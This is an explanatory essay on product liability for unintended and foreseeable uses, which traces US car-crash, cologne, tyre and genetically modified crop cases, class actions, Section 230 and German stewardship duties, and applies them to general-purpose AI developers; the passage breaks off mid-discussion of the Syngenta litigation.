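# Liability for uses a maker never advertised: US class actions, European product responsibility and general-purpose AI

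## What the law means by an unintended use

Product liability law decides when a company must pay for harm that its product causes. Many disputes concern a product that failed at its job, such as a bottle that exploded on the table. Cases are harder when a product causes harm outside its intended use, meaning the use for which the maker designed, described and advertised it. In the United States, judges developed most of this law case by case, and it varies from state to state. In the European Union, a common directive shapes national rules such as Germany's. Injured people now bring the same kind of claim against developers of general-purpose AI models and systems, which can do many different tasks and have no single advertised purpose.

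*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) arose from an accident at a building site in Santa Cruz. In August 1970 Ray Barker, who had little training on the site's high-lift loader, was filling in for its regular operator and raising lumber towards a second storey from ground that sloped sharply in several directions. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of lumber struck him as he scrambled away. The manufacturer argued that Barker had misused the loader, which did not suit steep terrain and was no substitute for a crane. But the loader had a mechanism for keeping its load level on a slope. A jury sided with the defence by 10 votes to 2. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment, partly because the trial judge had told jurors to measure the loader's design against its "intended use" and not its "reasonably foreseeable use". The court left the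 question of whether the loader was defective for a retrial.

The wider wording, which courts reached largely through cases about car crashes, also covers foreseeable misuse, meaning a use the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected. Barker's conduct was at worst careless use, since he wanted the loader to do its ordinary work. In deliberate misuse, the user knows the product was not built for that use, as when a teenager rocks a vending machine to shake out a drink. A third party's crime involves someone who may have no link to the buyer, such as a thief who steals a car and runs down a pedestrian. The last category is harm that nobody intended and no user's mistake explains. For example, grain from a genetically modified crop may get into a shipment for a country that has not approved it.

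None of these labels settles a case. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article for manufacturers in the trade publication *In Compliance Magazine*, lists outcomes that the legal scholar David Owen collected. Courts have called it foreseeable that workers would disable a machine's safety devices, and that a baby would drink furniture polish from a bright red container resembling a soft drink. They called it unforeseeable that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have disagreed about whether rocking a vending machine is foreseeable. One court put the limit at "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination", which gives an engineer little guidance. The answer can also change over time, because a misuse that nobody expected at the time of sale becomes easier to foresee with each report of it.

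### Careless makers and defective products

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care was owed. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) breaks it into duty, breach, injury and causation. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough to make it fair for the defendant to pay.

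Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the seller was careless. A commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product owes compensation for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller took "all possible care". The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law many judges follow, endorsed the rule in 1965. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* records that the vast majority of states adopted it. One justification is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can.

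The injured person must still prove a defect, and the Institute's 1998 Restatement sorts defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, such as a cracked part in one unit. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, present in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger the maker knew or should have known about. Suits over unintended uses mostly concern design and warnings, because the product was usually built as planned.

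Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. California's standard wording, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers a product "used or misused" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test suits only products for which everyday experience gives people some minimum idea of safety. The risk-utility test weighs the harm a safer design would prevent against that design's cost and any loss of usefulness. The factors the court listed in *Barker* were the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of an alternative design, and its drawbacks for the product and users.

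The burden of proof differs between states. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The judges reasoned that the maker holds most of the technical evidence. In Massachusetts, the claimant must show that a feasible change would have reduced the risk without costing too much or spoiling the product. Under the state's model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), a maker also cannot escape liability simply by warning if a slight change in design would prevent serious harm.

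This kind of weighing looks much like asking whether the maker was careful, and a later California court said that negligence and strict liability "merge" in design cases. The one difference under *Barker* is that jurors applying strict liability judge the product with hindsight, so a maker that took sensible precautions can still lose.

A maker can also use the user's own conduct as a defence. In California, a maker avoids strict liability if it proves that an unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause of the injury. If misuse was only one cause, it can reduce the award. In Massachusetts, someone who knew that the product was defective and dangerous, used it unreasonably anyway and was hurt as a result recovers nothing.

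### Crimes, lost money and public harm

A superseding cause is a later act, often a third party's crime, that a court treats as ending the maker's responsibility. To rely on a crime as a superseding cause, a negligent defendant must show, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it had created. A California appeals court refused to apply that test to a design claim after a man threw concrete through a truck's windshield and killed the driver. The man had not chosen the truck because its windshield was badly angled or weak, so it made no sense to ask whether he had exploited the defect.

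New York's highest court took a stricter view of causation in litigation over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. Victims alleged that social media companies had radicalised the gunman through addictive design. The court was split but dismissed every claim before trial (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority found the shooter's acts "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It limited that conclusion to a case in which the alleged addiction harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. The judge with the deciding vote had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could link platform design to harm to young users' own mental health.

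Under the economic loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate financial loss without injury or property damage, even if the loss was predictable. For example, a shop that loses a day's trade because a faulty crane blocks the street may have no negligence claim.

States and cities often plead public nuisance instead, which means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. They don't have to prove that a particular defective unit injured a particular buyer, and if they succeed, they can ask for money to repair the shared damage. Critics object that the theory can turn any widely sold product that causes social harm into a nuisance. Courts disagree about how far it applies beyond traditional cases such as blocked roads and polluted rivers.

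Section 230, a 1996 US statute, also shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, unless the service itself helped to create that content. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes the usual test as whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful, and illustrates it with a case about a flatmate-finding website. The statute protected the site's open text box, even when users entered discriminatory preferences, but not the search tools the site had built to filter people by sex, sexual orientation or whether they had children.

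Chatbot output does not fit this distinction well. One view is that Section 230 does not protect the developer because the program composes the text; the opposing view is that the output derives entirely from users' prompts and other people's data. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) argues for protection because its absence could stifle useful tools. Even a service with a good Section 230 argument may now wait longer to benefit from it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that a federal appeals panel refused to let Meta immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of protection.

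### One suit for many people

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many with the same claim, if a court certifies the class. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) lists the federal requirements under Rule 23. The class must be too large for everyone to join individually; more than 40 members is generally enough. Its members must share at least one question whose answer would move the whole case forward. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest, and they and their lawyers must represent the others fairly. When the suit is for money, as it usually is, the shared questions must also *predominate* over individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Members receive notice and may opt out, and those who stay are bound by the result. Most cases settle, and a judge must approve the terms as fair.

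Misuse makes predominance harder to establish. A single trial can fairly bind thousands of absent people only if the evidence about one of them answers most of the questions about the rest. Evidence from one car can show whether the whole model lacks a certain part, but not how each driver behaved, what each had read or how badly each was hurt. Lawyers therefore tend to build classes around a loss that every buyer shares, such as having overpaid for a flawed product. Because tort law disfavours claims for purely financial loss, these suits rely heavily on warranty and consumer-protection statutes.

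Multidistrict litigation (MDL) groups separate federal suits before one judge for the stages before trial. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1407*, the suits need only share one or more factual questions, and any still unresolved after those stages go back to the courts they came from. Each plaintiff keeps an individual claim, so nobody has to show that common questions predominate. MDLs can be very large, and the Congressional Research Service's *Multidistrict and Multicircuit Litigation* mentions more than 2,400 cases against opioid manufacturers and distributors. An MDL may itself contain proposed class actions. Neither grouping suits into an MDL nor certifying a class is a finding that the defendant did wrong.

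### Three things called stewardship

Product stewardship is the idea that a maker remains responsible for how its product is handled, used and disposed of after sale. The phrase covers three obligations with little in common legally. In US litigation over genetically modified seed, farmers have argued that a seed company owes them a duty of care in how it releases a crop and controls its spread. This negligence claim fails if the court finds no such duty. German tort law has an established product monitoring duty (*Produktbeobachtungspflicht*), which requires a maker to watch its product after sale and react to dangers that appear. Producer responsibility (*Produktverantwortung*) belongs to waste law and obliges makers to take products back or pay for their disposal and clean-up. This obligation applies even if nobody was careless or hurt, and meeting it does not fulfil the monitoring duty.

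American law has a narrower version of the German duty. In Massachusetts, a seller that learns of a significant danger after the sale must warn buyers and expected users, but only if a careful seller would do so, it can identify the people at risk, they can act on the warning, and the danger justifies the burden of giving it. The maker of a garden machine sold for cash twenty years ago may not know whom to warn, but a company that provides software through user accounts would find it hard to claim the same.

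### Why general-purpose AI strains the idea

The maker of a loader can point to the slopes its manual excludes. When Microsoft announced its AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023, it offered help with writing an email, planning a five-day holiday in Hawaii, preparing for a job interview and making up a trivia quiz. If a product is advertised as helping with almost anything, very few uses fall outside its advertised purpose, so a developer that claims misuse has to rely on something other than its advertising to show that a use was unintended.

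The obvious place for a maker to exclude a use is its terms of use, but Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, doubt that this will hold. They imagine a company that labels its tool's answers "informational only" while its engineers make those answers more confident because customers prefer them that way. They predict that such disclaimers will lose practical force long before a verdict. This is a forecast by product-liability lawyers based on a hypothetical case, but it agrees with the Massachusetts rule that a warning does not excuse an easily corrected design.

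The design tests are also hard to apply to chatbots. The consumer-expectations test relies on settled expectations, and few people have them about what a chatbot should do with a strange or desperate request. Under the risk-utility test, a filter that blocks a poisoner's question may also block a nurse's, so jurors would have to weigh one person's injury against lost usefulness across thousands of unrelated tasks. Claimants can reduce the problem by challenging a single feature, such as a missing age check or a safeguard switched off by default. Ulmer and his co-authors see courts moving towards this feature-by-feature approach in software cases.

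Foreseeability may prove the most contested point. California courts require a defendant to foresee only the general character of a harm, not the precise way it comes about, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025). By that standard, almost every familiar kind of wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of a system that writes, plans and advises. A developer that tests its model for dangerous requests before release also creates a written record of what it foresaw. In Compliance Magazine similarly warns manufacturers of ordinary goods that listing a hazard in a risk assessment could later look like an admission. Developers can cite the Buffalo ruling in response. Under that ruling, one user's carefully planned crime is not the natural result of a design just because the maker was generally aware that some users would do terrible things.

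## Car crashes and the move from intended use to foreseeable use

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable use", which helped Ray Barker win his appeal in California, came out of a dispute over whether a car's intended use includes crashing. In the 1960s General Motors argued in court that it does not. The company accepted a duty to sell cars free of hidden defects that might cause an accident, but denied any duty to make the accident survivable. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions on this within two years.

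### Two crashes and two answers

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side of the station wagon collapsed onto him, and he died. Barbara Evans, who represented his estate, blamed the car's X-shaped frame, which had no steel rails along its sides. She argued that rails would have given him more protection in the collision, not that they would have prevented it.

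In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit ended the plaintiff's case by two votes to one, before anyone had heard evidence about the car's frame. The majority accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions but ruled that crashing was no part of a car's "intended purpose". It observed that the company also knew people sometimes drove into water, yet nobody suggested it had to fit cars with pontoons. The majority said that cars that were safe to crash might be desirable, but that requiring them was a job for legislators.

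Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people were dying on American roads each year, and he thought a maker owed its customers reasonable protection in predictable accidents that a careful driver could not avoid. He also pointed to an advertisement for the 1959 Oldsmobile, another General Motors car, which promoted its side rails as "added protection against impacts on the body sides". That advertisement made it harder for General Motors to argue that crashes had nothing to do with the purpose of its other cars.

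Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The Corvair's solid steering shaft began a few inches ahead of the front tyres, and Larsen alleged that this made it act as a spear pointed at the driver in a crash like his. The trial judge ruled for General Motors, finding the case closely related to *Evans*. The Eighth Circuit reversed in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968).

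The judges kept the phrase "intended use" but read it more realistically. Cars are for travelling on public roads, and nobody can do that without some risk of a crash. The opinion cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that injured or killed someone. The judges therefore considered collisions "statistically inevitable" and required makers to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused. On this reasoning, a crash is not misuse, because it is part of normal driving. Later courts extended the principle.

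The *Larsen* court also addressed the pontoon argument. It said makers "are not insurers" and don't have to build a car that is crash-proof or floats. They pay only for the extra injury that the bad design caused. If a driver would have broken an arm in any car but suffered brain damage because of a badly placed steering shaft, the maker owes compensation only for the brain damage. The court saw no reason to leave the matter to Congress, because the vehicle safety law Congress passed in 1966 expressly preserved judge-made liability, even for makers that met the federal standards.

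The ruling sent Larsen's claims back to the trial court without deciding whether the Corvair was badly designed. General Motors introduced an energy-absorbing steering column for 1967, and Marquis, in *The General Motors energy absorbing column*, expected it to improve drivers' chances in many head-on crashes. But the new column could not by itself show what had been practical in 1963. Larsen's allegation that other cars already protected drivers better was a stronger point.

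Most courts came to follow *Larsen*. Law review articles criticised *Evans* as too restrictive, Maryland's highest court sided with *Larsen* in 1974, and *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* later called it the landmark decision on injuries that a design makes worse. Courts also applied its reasoning to people outside the car. In 1963 a federal judge in Texas had rejected a claim for a child who rode his bicycle into the tail fins of a parked Dodge. Ten years later, *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc* cited *Larsen* in support of a child's claim over a parked Volkswagen bus, on the ground that the company could expect children to play around parked vehicles.

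The Seventh Circuit took longer to abandon *Evans*. A trial judge in the Southern District of Indiana still quoted it as the rule in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1976), and the appeals court overruled it in the same case a year later. The *Evans* judges had been trying to predict the Indiana Supreme Court's view of the law, and in 1990 that court adopted the reasoning of *Larsen*.

### Cologne on a candle, tyres at 100 miles an hour

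An accident much less common than a car crash happened in a Maryland basement in June 1969. Two teenagers noticed that a lit candle had no scent, so one of them, 15-year-old Randy Williams, poured on some of Faberge's Tigress cologne, which the owner of the house kept there to freshen laundry. She poured it just below the flame, and it flared up and burned Williams's friend Nancy Moran, 17, on the neck and breasts. The cologne was about 82% alcohol, and its vapour could catch fire at 73°F, roughly room temperature. Faberge knew that it was flammable, and the spray version had a warning on it, but the bottle did not.

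A jury awarded Moran $27,000 and her father about $2,700 for medical bills. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and a first appeals court agreed because it found no evidence that Faberge should have expected anyone to use cologne in this way. The Maryland Court of Appeals restored the award in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975). The majority held that Faberge needed to foresee only that cologne in a home might come near a flame, not that someone would try to scent a candle with it. For example, a woman at her dressing table might light a cigarette beside the open bottle or knock the bottle over onto a candle. The question was whether the harm fell within "a general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated.

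The low cost of a warning also counted against Faberge. A warning needs only a little more printing on a label, so the judges thought the balance would almost always favour giving one. The jurors could consider Faberge's 27 years of sales without an accident, but that record did not oblige them to find for the company.

In the Fifth Circuit case *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), Shelby Leleux had bought a new Mercury Cougar, which had a 425-horsepower engine and could exceed 100 miles per hour. Ford had fitted it with tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested for a maximum safe speed of about 85. In Goodyear's own tests at 95 to 100 miles per hour, about a tenth of these tyres failed within half an hour. The owner's manual advised high-speed tyres for continuous driving above 90, but did not say whether the car already had them. Early one morning in 1976, after a night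 of drinking, Leleux was breaking the law as he drove at over 100 on a Louisiana back road, and the tread came off a rear tyre. He died in the crash, and his passenger was seriously injured.

A trial judge held Ford and Goodyear liable, and the appeals court upheld the judgment against Ford. Louisiana law required a product to be safe in "normal use", which the court read as covering every reasonably foreseeable use. Ford had marketed a powerful car to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to speed.

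The Seventh Circuit had been much more lenient in 1967, when it held in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* that General Motors had no duty to play down a car's reserve power in its advertising in case a reckless driver misused it. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Ford lost for fitting tyres that could not cope with the car's speed and not clearly telling the buyer, rather than for building a fast car.

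Louisiana later narrowed its rule by statute. The test is now "reasonably anticipated use", which means a use the maker should expect from an ordinary person in similar circumstances. The Fifth Circuit looks at what the maker should have expected at the time of manufacture, and contrasts this test with the older one, which covered all reasonably foreseeable misuses. A claim like the one against Ford would probably be harder to win in Louisiana today.

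### Where the duty stops

Some dangers are so obvious that a warning would add nothing. Even the *Larsen* court noted that knives cut and axes split. Under the rule, as the legal scholar Ausness describes it, sellers need not warn about hazards the average consumer should know. In *Lebouef*, Ford argued that everyone knows speeding is dangerous. The court agreed about speeding in general, but an ordinary driver would not have known that the tread might come off these particular tyres.

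The obviousness of a danger is a weaker defense when the claim is about bad design, because a guard can save a worker's hand even if the worker can see the blade. Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998) describes how Minnesota's highest court ruled in 1976 that an obvious danger could defeat a claim, then dropped the rule six years later. Obviousness is now one factor among several, both in Minnesota and in the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement.

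Misuse that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen generally defeats a claim. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), an instruction that judges there ordinarily give in every product liability case, limits a supplier's duty to purposes and manners of use it could reasonably foresee. A careless use can still be foreseeable. *The Misuse of Product Misuse* (Adler and Popper, 2019) gives the example of someone trimming tall weeds with a power mower, which may be careless but is easy for a mower company to predict. Adler was a commissioner at the US consumer safety regulator, and the article argues strongly for protecting careless users, but on this distinction it follows settled case law.

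A change to the product after sale can also end the maker's responsibility. According to Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, this defence applies only if the product was in a materially different condition at the time of the accident and the change caused the injury. Even then, the maker may have to plan for the change, because the Restatement's comments extend liability to "foreseeable product misuse, alteration, and modification" (In Compliance Magazine). For example, workers have an obvious reason to remove a factory machine's guard if it makes the machine much slower.

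A user's carelessness more often reduces an award than defeats it. Adler and Popper cite a federal case in which a court reduced the damages because the user of sauna equipment was 35% at fault. They list only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. as places where any contributing negligence by the injured person still bars a negligence claim. Under Maryland's rule, Nancy Moran could have recovered nothing if the jury had found her even slightly careless, but it found that she was not. A deliberate crime by someone else also raises a problem of causation, as in the later disputes over easily stolen cars and stalkers' use of tracking devices.

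### Weighing one safeguard

Section 2 of the Restatement makes foreseeability part of the definition of a defect. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm" and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". The same test applies to warnings, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design. Under comment p, foreseeable misuse counts when deciding whether the maker should have chosen the alternative. But some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and expensive to prevent that the seller has no duty to guard against it.

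A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has declined to adopt this one. The most disputed part was the requirement that claimants in most design cases show a safer alternative, according to *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997). Henderson, who helped draft the Restatement, argued that a consumer can reasonably expect only a reasonable design, so a separate consumer-expectations test adds nothing. About half the states have dropped or restricted that test in favour of risk-utility, by the count in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024).

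The weighing concerns one proposed change, not the value of the whole product. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts quotes the scholar David Owen, who calls this a "micro-balance". Suppose a company sells portable heaters, and some owners drape wet clothes over them. The proposed change could be a switch that turns the heater off when something covers it. The figures in this table are invented.

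| | Original estimate | Rarer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the switch per heater | $6 | $6 |
| Heaters sold | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance that misuse of a heater causes a fire during its lifetime | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average harm per fire | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Share of that harm the switch prevents | 60% | 60% |
| **Total cost of the switches** | **$3 million** | **$3 million** |
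| **Harm prevented** | **$4.5 million** | **$2.25 million** |

With the original estimate, the company can expect 50 fires that do $7.5 million of harm. The switch would cost $3 million and prevent 60% of that harm, or $4.5 million, so a jury could find the heater defective without the switch. If the misuse causes fires half as often, the switch costs more than the harm it prevents. The two amounts are equal when the chance of a fire is 1 in 15,000.

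The number of heaters makes no difference here, because doubling sales doubles both totals, but it would matter if the company also had to pay a fixed amount to develop the switch. The calculation should also include any loss of usefulness. In the original case, the switch prevents $9 of harm per heater and costs $6. If the switch kept turning the heater off for no reason, and the average owner would pay more than $3 to avoid that nuisance, the heater would be better without it. Jurors rarely see figures this neat, and the chance of misuse is often the least certain of them.

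### The problem of hindsight

Jurors are also asked to estimate that chance after the accident has happened, when it is hard to imagine that nobody saw it coming. William Prosser, a leading scholar of tort law, wrote in a passage the Maryland judges quoted in *Moran* that "almost nothing is entirely unforeseeable", since there is always some slight chance of even the strangest accident. The "general field of danger" test adds to the problem, because an accident is easier to foresee the more generally a court describes it. Anyone could predict that cologne might come into contact with a flame, even though few people would predict that a teenager would try to scent a candle with it.

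The case law gives the objection some support. The Maryland Court of Appeals acknowledged that one court had let a jury decide whether a maker should have foreseen paint getting into a painter's helper's eye, while another had ruled that nobody could foresee a housewife splashing cleaning fluid into her eye. The judges complained of a "semantic and subjective morass". They also repeated the "pessimistic imagination" limit, which does little to distinguish the two cases.

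Foreseeing a danger does not by itself make a company liable. A carmaker can foresee that someone will drive into a lake, but it does not have to fit pontoons. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a suit over the short front end of a Volkswagen van, the Fourth Circuit held that the *Larsen* rule would "not support recovery", even though crashes were foreseeable. The claimant must still show that the design created an unreasonable risk, which depends on the cost of the safeguard, the amount of harm it would prevent and its effect on the product.

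This reply works less well for warnings. Adding a line to a label costs almost nothing, so nearly any foreseeable danger seems to justify one, and the label could become so long that nobody reads it. Adler and Popper cite research finding that people often have understandable reasons for missing even a good warning. If so, the judges in *Moran* may have underestimated the drawbacks of adding warnings and overestimated how much they help.

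Evidence from before the accident protects better against hindsight. The dissenting judge in *Moran* cited an earlier case in which a furniture polish company knew of 32 children who had swallowed its product, ten of whom had died. Goodyear had likewise measured how often its tyres failed at high speed. Faberge knew that its cologne could burn but had no comparable history of accidents, so *Moran* is the case most open to the hindsight objection. California gives up part of this protection because *Barker* lets jurors judge a design with hindsight.

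### Warnings after the sale

Under the Restatement, new information can also create a new duty. Suppose the heater company reasonably estimated the chance of a fire at 1 in 20,000, but owners' reports later showed it was 1 in 10,000. Its original decision to leave out the switch might still be defensible. But under section 10, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quotes, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale "if a reasonable person in the seller's position would provide such a warning". Massachusetts applies conditions that match those in section 10, such as whether the seller can identify the people at risk.

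Manufacturers dislike this rule because it has no obvious end date. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the Restatement's drafters calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". The conditions are meant to limit the duty, and LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* summarises an Iowa ruling that a judge must explain them to the jury instead of just asking what was reasonable.

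States differ on how far the duty goes. Minnesota recognises it only in special circumstances. Its highest court found such circumstances in a case where Goodyear had kept selling tyres for a discontinued wheel rim. A New Mexico jury instruction, which NMOneSource publishes as *Duty of the supplier*, is broader and requires a supplier to use ordinary care once it learns, or should have learned, of a risk from the product's condition or the way people could use it. New Mexico's rule is closer to the German duty to monitor a product after sale.

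ArentFox Schiff's *When Must Manufacturers Anticipate Product Misuse?* points out that federal evidence rules and many state ones bar claimants from using later improvements to a product or its warnings to prove that the original design or warning was defective. A company might hesitate to make such improvements for fear of admitting that the originals were inadequate, but these rules limit that risk.

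## Genetically modified crops that reached the wrong market

Between 2000 and 2013, three genetically modified crops turned up in grain where regulators or foreign buyers did not allow them. Each time, American farmers sued the company that had developed the crop, arguing that it had breached a duty of stewardship. They wanted compensation mainly for lower grain prices. Unlike the drivers and passengers in the car cases, they had suffered no bodily injury, and most had never bought the seed.

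### StarLink corn in taco shells

Aventis CropScience engineered StarLink corn to produce Cry9C, a protein toxic to certain insects. Because the protein resembled known human allergens in several ways, the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed StarLink only for uses such as animal feed and ethanol. It also made Aventis responsible for keeping the corn out of food. For example, Aventis had to make every grower sign an agreement and tell growers to leave a 660-foot buffer around the crop.

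Keeping StarLink corn separate was hard, because corn pollen drifts between fields and grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms. *The StarLink Situation*, by Harl, Ginder and colleagues, reports that traces of StarLink turned up in Kraft taco shells in September 2000. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The StarLink Case* (2001) describes the large recall of tortillas, corn chips and other products that followed. Japan and South Korea stopped or sharply cut their imports of US corn.

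Corn farmers sued Aventis and a seed company that sold StarLink under licence, and 15 of the suits were consolidated as multidistrict litigation in Illinois. The farmers alleged that Aventis had ignored the EPA's conditions. They said it had told its seed representatives not to bother growers about separating the crop, because it expected the EPA to approve StarLink for food.

When Judge Moran ruled on the companies' motion to dismiss in *In re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation* (2002), he had to assume that the farmers' allegations were true. The farmers alleged that Aventis had a duty to keep StarLink out of human food and had failed to do so. Aventis argued that six steps lay between the EPA's approval and the fall in corn prices. Moran replied that the alleged duty was to prevent contamination, not to protect the price of corn, and that the price was only a way to measure the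 damage.

That duty depended largely on the EPA's conditions. Federal pesticide law barred the farmers from challenging the label the agency had approved, so they could not argue that 660 feet was too little. But they could argue that Aventis had broken the agency's rules or contradicted the label. The conditions also helped the farmers' nuisance claims because they required Aventis to enforce its agreements with growers, whereas a maker usually has little control over a product after selling it.

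The economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial loss, was a bigger obstacle. Moran explained that the rule began with disappointed buyers, who can bargain for a warranty. Courts later applied it to businesses that lose customers when a bridge closes, partly because almost anyone could claim some loss from the closure. The corn farmers fitted neither group well, because they had no chance to bargain with Aventis and were a large but limited group whose losses could be measured from commodity market prices. Moran still required each farmer to show physical harm to their own corn, and whether they could do so depended on how StarLink had got into it.

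| Route of contamination | Could the farmer claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer unknowingly bought contaminated seed | No | The farmer could have bargained for protection from the supplier |
| Pollen drifted in from a neighbour's field | Yes | It damaged the farmer's own crop |
| A carrier or grain elevator mixed the harvests | Yes | The farmer still owned a share of the mixed grain |
| A food manufacturer mixed the corn | No | The farmer no longer owned it |

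A farmer whose corn was not contaminated could therefore recover nothing, even if the scare had halved its price. Moran left open how much of the market loss farmers with contaminated corn could claim. Aventis later settled for $110 million, so the case produced no verdict on whether it had been careless. *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink* estimated that US producers lost between $25 million and $290 million in revenue, and found that federal support payments offset some of the loss.

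### Rice that Bayer never sold

Bayer's LL601 rice, which tolerated one of the company's weedkillers, had only reached field trials. In August 2006 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that it had found traces of LL601, which no regulator had approved for people to eat, in the commercial rice supply. Japan stopped importing US long-grain rice, and the European Union demanded tests on every shipment. Rice futures fell by nearly 14%, according to farmdoc daily (2011), a University of Illinois publication. The USDA later cleared LL601, but the export market had already suffered.

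*GMO Market Loss Litigation* (Grabanski, 2021) reports that more than 11,000 farmers, mills, exporters and other businesses brought claims against Bayer. The farmers said that Bayer had breached a stewardship duty by failing to contain its genetically modified rice until regulators at home and abroad had approved it. Some farmers also had to clean equipment or plant lower-yielding varieties.

In 2009 Judge Catherine Perry, who ran the federal cases from Missouri, ruled on which claims could go to trial. She rejected the public nuisance claims and the argument that breaking a federal rule was negligence in itself, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Partial summary judgment granted in genetically modified rice MDL* (2009). But she rejected Bayer's defence under the economic loss rule. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*,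 she did so because the farmers were not complaining about a defective product or about property covered by a contract.

That left ordinary negligence, and a series of test trials followed in state and federal courts. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million to settle with long-grain rice farmers. Grabanski puts the total cost to Bayer at $1.2 billion, including the verdicts that farmers and other businesses won. The facts were unusually bad for Bayer because it clearly had no permission to put LL601 on the market.

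### A duty to farmers who never bought the seed

In 2010 the USDA approved Syngenta's insect-resistant Viptera corn, which carried a trait called MIR162, for sale. Syngenta sold it before China had approved it for import, and it spread through the US corn supply. In November 2013 China began rejecting American corn that contained the trait, and it did not approve the trait until December 2014. farmdoc daily (2015) cites an estimated market loss of $1 billion to $2.9 billion. Grabanski gives a higher range of $3.95 billion to $5.77 billion, based on expert testimony supplied by the farmers' lead lawyer.

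About 50,000 plaintiffs had claims in the federal multidistrict litigation in Kansas, and others sued in Minnesota and Illinois. Most were farmers who had not planted Viptera. They alleged that Syngenta had misled the industry about how soon China would approve the corn, and had promised to keep it out of export markets but not done enough to do so.

Judge John Lungstrum of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2015), let the negligence claims proceed. He started from the modern default rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to create unreasonable risks for others. Syngenta's duty was to take reasonable care over the "timing, manner, and scope" of the launch. It could have met that duty by waiting for China to approve the corn, though there may have been other ways.

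Syngenta replied that a maker has no duty to control what customers do with a safe product. It cited cases in which courts had refused to hold companies responsible for the misuse of guns, mobile phones and medicines used to make methamphetamine. Lungstrum accepted that one could call any use that harms somebody else "misuse", but he saw two important differences between those cases and this one.

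In the cases Syngenta cited, a small minority of customers clearly misused the product. Viptera growers, by contrast, planted and sold their corn as intended, and the farmers alleged that they could not have prevented the contamination without Syngenta's help. Syngenta could therefore foresee the problem with virtually every customer. This reasoning resembles that of *Larsen*, where the judges treated car crashes as part of ordinary driving.

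The victims in the cases about guns, phones and drugs were also practically strangers to the maker, whereas corn farmers and seed companies belonged to what Lungstrum called an "inter-connected" market. Syngenta itself had described corn sellers as "stakeholders". Lungstrum thought the limits of that market would keep liability from spreading indefinitely. But those limits are loose, because he also allowed claims by growers of milo, a different grain whose price closely tracks that of corn.

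### Recovering a fall in price

The farmers tried to avoid the economic loss rule by pointing to contaminated corn, as the StarLink farmers had. Lungstrum rejected this argument because farmers had received the same lower price whether or not their own corn was contaminated. The contamination of a farmer's crop therefore had not caused that farmer's loss.

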